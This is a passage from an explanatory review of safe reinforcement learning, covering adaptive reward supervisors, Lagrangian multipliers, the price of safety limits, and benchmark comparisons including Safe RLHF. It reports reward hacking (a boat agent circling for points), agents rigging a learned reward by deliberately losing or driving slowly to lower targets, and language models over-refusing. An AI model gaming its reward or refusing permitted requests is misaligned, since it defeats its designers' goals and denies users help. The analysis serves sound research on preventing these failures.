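*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* gives some evidence on late detection in training. Its supervisor cuts the learning rate by 15 per cent when returns drop sharply, but does not change the reward. The researchers made 23 saved policies collapse by randomly reversing the learning signal, then let training continue. The supervised learner finished with a higher return than the ordinary one in 13 cases and a lower return in 10. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at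 least this favourable about a third of the time. Each method did better in two of the four most severe collapses, and at least one policy never recovered. This evidence is weaker than the paper's claim of substantially fewer late failures suggests.

A policy can also satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. A supervisor that monitored the score would have rated the boat-racing agent that circled for points highly. The liveness requirement that Mustafa and colleagues propose helps only if it describes the right goal. A requirement to finish the course within a set time would have revealed the problem, but the agent would have met a requirement to keep hitting targets, because it hit them as it circled.

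The lower-layer learner doesn't optimise the supervisor's measure, which helps. But the supervisor does optimise it, by trying many rewards and keeping the one that scores best. If one of those rewards produces a policy that exploits a flaw in the measure, the search will tend to select it.

### When a learner could gain from steering its reward

A learner that expects its behaviour to affect future rewards may have a reason to influence the supervisor. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. In its example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can secure the easier goal by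 asking the mother.

They call such a process riggable, because the agent's policy changes which reward it can expect. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. Uninfluenceability is a stricter condition, under which the reward depends only on facts about the environment and the agent merely discovers it. For instance, if both parents are certain to give the same answer, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

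An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping sides. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

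A supervisor that lowers a target when the car fails to reach it creates a similar opportunity. Suppose the learner loses 4 points per second for effort when it holds 25 m/s, and 1 when it holds 19 m/s. While the target is 25, driving at 19 also incurs a tracking penalty of 18 points per second, for a total of 19. If the car drives at 19 for five seconds, the learner loses 75 points more than it would have at 25. If the supervisor then lowers the target to 19, the learner loses 3 points per second less than it would by holding 25 under the old target, so it recovers the 75 points in 25 seconds and gains from then on.

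The learner has this incentive only if it counts rewards from after the change. In the 2021 framework, it trains as though the current target and weights will last forever. Driving slowly then loses 19 points per second instead of 4, with no prospect of an easier target, so the best policy is to drive at 25. The multiplier method also removes the incentive if the learner treats the current multiplier as constant. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent has the multipliers in its state, but they are updated only when the agent is in use, so training gives it no incentive to steer them.

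This protection depends on how the learner handles old data. If it adds up the rewards it received before and after an update, it may credit the slow driving for the easier target that followed. Mustafa and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the cost of every recorded moment under the reward being tested.

Training with a fixed reward removes the learner's incentive to influence how the supervisor changes the reward, but its behavior can still affect those changes. A car that drives slowly because its policy is poor can still cause the supervisor to lower the target speed. One way to prevent this, suggested by Armstrong and colleagues' stronger condition, is to set the target from an independent measurement of road friction instead of from the car's failure to reach it.

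## What safety costs in task performance

A supervisor that lowers a car's target speed makes the car safer but delays its arrival. Some of this delay is unavoidable if even the fastest policy within the safety limit would arrive later than before. Any further delay comes from a badly chosen reward or a learner that has not found the best policy.

The unavoidable loss from a constraint is the best return a policy can earn without it, minus the best return a policy can earn while obeying it. This loss depends on the task and the limit, not on the algorithm. Any further loss is tuning loss, which better settings or a better algorithm could recover.

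### The price of the delivery robot's limit

The delivery robot's fast policy earns a reward of 10 at an average cost of 5, and its slow policy earns 6 at a cost of 1. If the average cost must stay within a limit d between 1 and 5, the robot earns the most by driving fast on a share (d − 1)/4 of its deliveries and slowly on the rest. It then earns 6 + 4 × (d − 1)/4 = 5 + d, which is 5 − d less than the 10 it would earn without a limit.

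| Cost limit | Best return | Price of the limit | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 or more |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the limit is 3 and the designer fixes the multiplier at 2. The robot always drives slowly and earns 6, which is 4 less than it would earn without a limit. The robot could earn 8 within the same limit, so safety accounts for only 2 of the 4 lost, and the other 2 are tuning loss.

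This division makes sense only for policies that obey the limit. A robot that always drives fast earns 10 and appears to lose nothing. The same problem affects published comparisons. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Constrained Policy Optimization earned more reward than CAPO, but it stayed above the cost limit of 25 even after training stabilised. Some of its lead may be reward that no compliant policy could earn.

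### The multiplier as a marginal price

Loosening the robot's limit from 3 to 4 raises the best return from 8 to 9, a gain of 1, which equals the multiplier. Economists call such a number a shadow price, the value of one more unit of something scarce, which here is permitted cost.

The equality follows from the Lagrangian, in which a policy gains λ for every unit of cost below the limit. Raising the limit by Δ therefore adds λΔ to every policy's score. If λ* is the best multiplier for the old limit, the highest score at λ* rises by exactly λ*Δ, and no policy within the new limit can earn more than that highest score. When the duality gap is zero, the highest score under the old limit equals the best return R*(d), so

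R*(d + Δ) ≤ R*(d) + λ*Δ

Loosening the limit improves task performance by at most λ* per unit, and tightening it reduces performance by at least λ* per unit. The actual change nearly equals this bound for small changes on a smooth curve, but can differ a lot from it for large ones. For example, if the robot's limit rises from 3 to 7, the bound on the gain is 4, but the robot gains only 2 because it already drives fast all the time once the limit reaches 5.

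The multiplier can help a person set the limit. Suppose the reward counts euros earned and the constraint limits near misses. If the multiplier settles at 1, the robot gives up one euro of earnings to avoid one more near miss. If its owner would pay 50 euros to avoid a near miss, the limit is too loose.

The multiplier doesn't measure the total return lost to the safety limit. In the earlier example of a wet road, with both costs doubled and a limit of 6, the best multiplier is 0.5, but the limit lowers the best return by 2, from 10 to 8. On a dry road, the same limit doesn't lower the best return. On ice, no policy can meet the limit, so there is no constrained return to compare with the unconstrained one.

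The performance lost to safety can also vary from state to state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, trains a network to estimate a separate multiplier for every state. As with the delivery robot's limits, a multiplier of zero means the constraint has no effect, a finite positive one means it is active, and an infinite one means it is infeasible. Since the network can't output infinity, the software treats any value above a chosen threshold as infinite. A designer could use these multipliers, unlike a single one, to see where on the road safety greatly reduces performance.

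Preventing the last few violations often lowers task performance the most per violation. In Tomashevskiy's motorway-merging tests, the fixed constraints lowered the reward by about 0.36 points for each violation they prevented, and the adaptive constraints lowered it by about 3 points for each further violation. These estimates are rough because they come from comparing three trained systems, and nobody knows how far each one was from the best possible policy.

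### Staying close to the old reward

The search by Mustafa and colleagues favours reward parameters close to the old ones, but distance between parameters is a poor measure of lost performance. Raising the delivery robot's multiplier from 0.99 to 1.01 switches it from the fast policy to the slow one and cuts its return from 10 to 6, while raising it further to 100 has no additional effect.

The same mismatch occurs with the framework's quadratic rewards. In a simple system, the control action u sets how fast an error x grows or shrinks. If the learner minimises qx² + ru² over time, without discounting, the best policy is to push back with strength √(q/r) times the error.

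| Change in weights | Distance moved | Strength before | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| q from 10 to 20, r stays at 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| r from 1 to 0.1, q stays at 10 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 10 |
| q from 10 to 100, r from 1 to 10 | 90.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The smallest of the three changes triples the strength of the response, while the largest has no effect on it. A supervisor that selects the smallest change would therefore select the most disruptive one.

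A better argument for staying close is that the supervisor's forecasts are more reliable near parameters it has already tried. But safe Bayesian optimisation already accounts for this, since its bounds widen farther from the data. A further penalty on distance makes the supervisor more cautious without giving it any information about performance.

The supervisor could instead estimate how each candidate policy would score under the original reward. It already recalculates recorded costs for new weights, so it could use the same recording for this estimate, within the limits discussed earlier. Under the original reward, a car would still score best at 25 m/s on a wet road, so every safe policy would score badly. This matters little if the supervisor uses the score only to rank safe candidates.

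Mustafa and colleagues argue that a system's needs and priorities change with its circumstances, so they might object to measuring performance by the original reward. If they are right, the designer needs a fixed measure of task performance, such as travel time. Without one, the supervisor can eliminate any measured loss of performance by changing how performance is measured.

A related method limits the loss of return directly. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models that adapt to new tasks while in use, with a multiplier that changes between episodes. It tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on some of the training tasks. The ceiling is the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75 per cent of the return without a penalty. The multiplier then varies between zero and that ceiling. When used on the training tasks,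 its peak averaged between a quarter and a half of the ceiling.

This gives the designer a rough idea of how much the supervisor can reduce performance, at least on tasks like those in the test. But it also limits safety. If meeting the safety constraint on a new task requires giving up 40 per cent of the return, the multiplier may reach its ceiling while violations continue.

### From Safety Gym to return–cost curves

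For several years, the standard reference on the trade-off between safety and performance was *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the Safety Gym tasks. They found that simple multiplier methods were competitive with more elaborate algorithms. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues claimed a new state of the art on Safety Gym with their PID-controlled multiplier. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with more kinds of robot, found multiplier methods the safest overall. Methods derived from Constrained Policy Optimization kept their reward close to an unconstrained learner's but were less safe, especially in high-dimensional tasks.

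Rankings like these compare algorithms only with one another, so they don't show how much of the lost reward was due to the limit. Measuring that requires an estimate of the best return at every level of cost. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) provides such estimates for eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four of the tasks, a simple robot moves around hazards, and in the other four, a simulated robot runs as fast as it can under a speed constraint.

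They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, for 35 million steps per run. Plotting each multiplier's average return against its average cost gives a curve called an empirical Pareto frontier. Its slope shows how much return would rise if the limit allowed one more unit of cost. Tightening the limit therefore lowers return a lot where the curve is steep and very little where it is flat.

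The slopes differed between and within tasks, so a limit of 25 could be demanding in one task and lenient in another. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both a steep and a flat part of its curve. They suggest limits of 20 and 150 for driving in a circle, and 5 and 400 for three of the four running robots.

The frontier is only an estimate of the best possible return. It shows what one learning algorithm achieved with a fixed penalty, so a better algorithm could raise it. The results also varied considerably between repeated runs.

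The multipliers λ in this study must also be converted to give penalties in the original units, because Spoor and colleagues use the rescaling from Stooke and colleagues, which multiplies the cost part of each policy update by a factor β. The converted penalty is λβ. If the cost part is five times as large as the reward part before rescaling, β is 0.2, and a multiplier of 2 means a penalty of 0.4 units of reward per unit of cost.

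In theory, rescaling also means that no fixed multiplier except 1 can hold a policy at a compromise between return and cost. If the learner knew both parts exactly and recalculated β at every step, every small update would reduce cost if the multiplier were above 1 and increase return if it were below 1. The experiments still produced smooth curves, presumably because real updates are noisy and the software averages β over time. But this is a good reason to use the slope of the curve, rather than the multiplier, to estimate how much return is lost for each unit of cost reduction.

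### Automatic and fixed multipliers

The best fixed multiplier from the sweep also serves as a benchmark for methods that adjust the multiplier automatically. Spoor and colleagues compared it with the ordinary update and a PID update at two cost limits per task. They found that no method was consistently best, and that the best one could change within a single task when the limit changed.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the study, covered only the four navigation tasks, with 10 million training steps and a limit of 25 for the comparison with fixed values. The ordinary update matched the best fixed multiplier in two tasks and earned more reward in the other two, pressing buttons and pushing a box. The advantage in the pushing task is less certain because training had not fully converged. An automatic multiplier can beat the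 best fixed one because it changes what the learner experiences. In these runs, it let the learner pursue reward first and then pulled it back within the limit, whereas a well-chosen fixed penalty made the learner cautious from the start.

The earlier version also compared the ordinary update with a PID update without a derivative term. For three of the tasks, the table shows the best return while the policy was within the limit and the share of steps with violations after the policy first reached the limit.

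| Task | Ordinary update: best return | Ordinary update: violations | PID update: best return | PID update: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | Never reached the limit |
| Buttons | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |

The PID update did better on the circle and pushing tasks and worse on the other two. Its failure on the goal task was a tuning problem, since the ordinary update found a compliant policy there. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, so other settings might have fixed it. Picking the best moment from each run also favours methods whose return fluctuates, because a noisy curve has higher peaks.

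Finding the best fixed value took far more computation than running an automatic update. The sweep accounts for 2,000 of the study's 2,480 training runs, at about 23 processor-core hours each. It is useful for measuring other methods, but few designers could run such a sweep for a new task. Automatic updates also need tuning. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate may lead to low reward, while smaller settings may lead to violations.

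### Large gains in safety for little return

Some methods remove most of the cost while barely changing the task score. *Saute RL* (2022) adds safety information to the learner's state, much as Jiang and colleagues add accumulated cost. In its tests, a simulated car drove to goals among hazards. The table shows results from training. Its last column gives the cost that the worst 1 per cent of episodes reached or exceeded.

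| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83.00 |
| Multiplier on the worst outcomes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 39.00 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Sauté cut the mean cost by about 99 per cent, while the task score changed by 5 per cent. The paper labels the task score a cost, so it isn't clear whether the lower number is a loss. Either way, the change is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.45. The multiplier on the worst outcomes had a mean cost of 1, but the last column shows that one episode in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more.

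This is a single task, and avoiding hazards may reduce performance on it only slightly. A car loses little time by taking a somewhat longer route around an obstacle, but in a narrow corridor it may have to stop.

### Where safety and performance rise together

On the true frontier between safety and return, making a policy safer lowers its return, except where the curve is flat. But most learned policies are not on the frontier, so a method that brings them closer can improve both.

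One source of avoidable loss is a poor estimate of danger. Many algorithms use a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost of each action. If the critic overestimates that cost everywhere, the policy avoids safe actions that would earn high reward. *Safe But Not Sorry* (2025) makes the critic cautious mainly in regions where it is uncertain or where costs are high. It reports about 40 per cent fewer violations with similar or higher reward, and an 83 per cent smaller error in the critic's estimate of how cost changes. This is more accurately described as removing some tuning loss than as breaking the trade-off between safety and performance, as the paper puts it, because a better critic does not reduce the reward lost to the safety limit itself.

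Random exploration near a hazard also causes accidents that a steadier policy would avoid. AutoSafe blends the learner's action with a backup action, which also reduces this randomness. If the backup has a weight of one half, the variance of the executed action falls to a quarter. Cao and colleagues report task performance that matches or exceeds that of other safe learning methods, and they trained a physical cart to balance a pole. Some of the improvement may come from the backup controller, which builds in knowledge that the other learners may not have had.

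Safety and performance also rise together when an accident ends the task. This probably explains the results of MMOSRL, the supervisor that Yang and colleagues tested in simulated driving. Its success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than that of PSL-MORL, the best earlier method, and it reduced collisions by 2.8 per cent and lane departures by 1.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues don't say explicitly that these reductions are in percentage points, but they add up to 3.9, which suggests that they are. If so, every additional success would be a drive that would otherwise have ended in a collision or a lane departure.

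The result favors supervisory reward tuning, but it doesn't measure how much the safety requirements reduce task performance. Both systems in the comparison are meant to drive safely, and a success rate doesn't show whether the car drove more slowly. Estimating the reduction would require comparing travel times on successful drives with and without the safety requirements.

### Helpfulness and harm in language models

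The multiplier method is also used to train language models, where the reward measures how helpful an answer is and the constraint limits how harmful it can be. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a model to predict each. They then applied the multiplier method to the two models' scores and reported a better balance than with fixed weights.

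Here the constraint itself reduces helpfulness by requiring the model to refuse harmful requests, and over-refusal adds tuning loss. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, of which ten look risky but only four would lead to a harmful answer. If each answer earns 1 and the limit allows no harmful ones, the best policy refuses four requests and earns 96. A model that can't tell the ten apart has to refuse them all and earns 90. The limit accounts for 4 of the lost reward and over-refusal for the other 6, which the model could recover by learning to distinguish the requests better, but not through a higher multiplier.

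The form of the limit can also affect how much task performance is lost. *Safe RLHF* limits the average harm score, and its harmless answers can score below zero, so nine answers at −1 can offset one at +9. *The Weakest Link* (2026) prevents this by setting a worst-case limit instead. The best policy under a worst-case limit can't outperform the best policy under an average limit at the same level, because every policy that meets the worst-case limit also meets the average one.

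All of this depends on the learned harm score. If a dangerous answer is scored as harmless, it does not raise the multiplier, and if medical questions are scored as harmful, the model learns to refuse them. Neither mistake shows up in a curve of predicted helpfulness against predicted harm.

### Why results from different benchmarks cannot be pooled

These results can't be averaged into a typical loss of performance because their units differ. Constraint violations may be measured in steps inside a hazard, steps above a speed limit or points on a learned harm scale. Returns also differ in scale. In the navigation tasks above, a good return is about 47 for driving in a circle and about 5 for pressing buttons.

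A multiplier's size depends on the units of both the reward and the safety cost. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the largest multiplier that kept at least three quarters of the return was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 for a car and a running cheetah, and 30 for two other robots. A multiplier of 20 would therefore be moderate for some of these tasks and excessive for others.

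Percentage reductions are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the baseline. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a control technique that estimates and cancels disturbances to the multiplier update. It reports reductions of up to 74 per cent in the number of violations, 89 per cent in their size and 67 per cent in average cost. These are best cases, and a method that starts from frequent violations has more of them to remove. A 74 per cent reduction therefore doesn't show that this method is safer than one with a 40 per cent reduction on other tasks.

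Even the ranking of the methods varies between robots and studies. *GUARD* found that multiplier methods had trouble earning reward with robot arms, while hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety. But the hierarchical methods struggled to learn a safe policy with a four-legged robot. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers even after considerable tuning, although Stooke and colleagues had found a clear advantage for PID control.

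A fair comparison would train each method on the same task with the same cost limit, and always report the policy's return together with the cost it reached. Repeating the comparison at several limits would show whether one method is better at all of them or only at the limit its designers chose.
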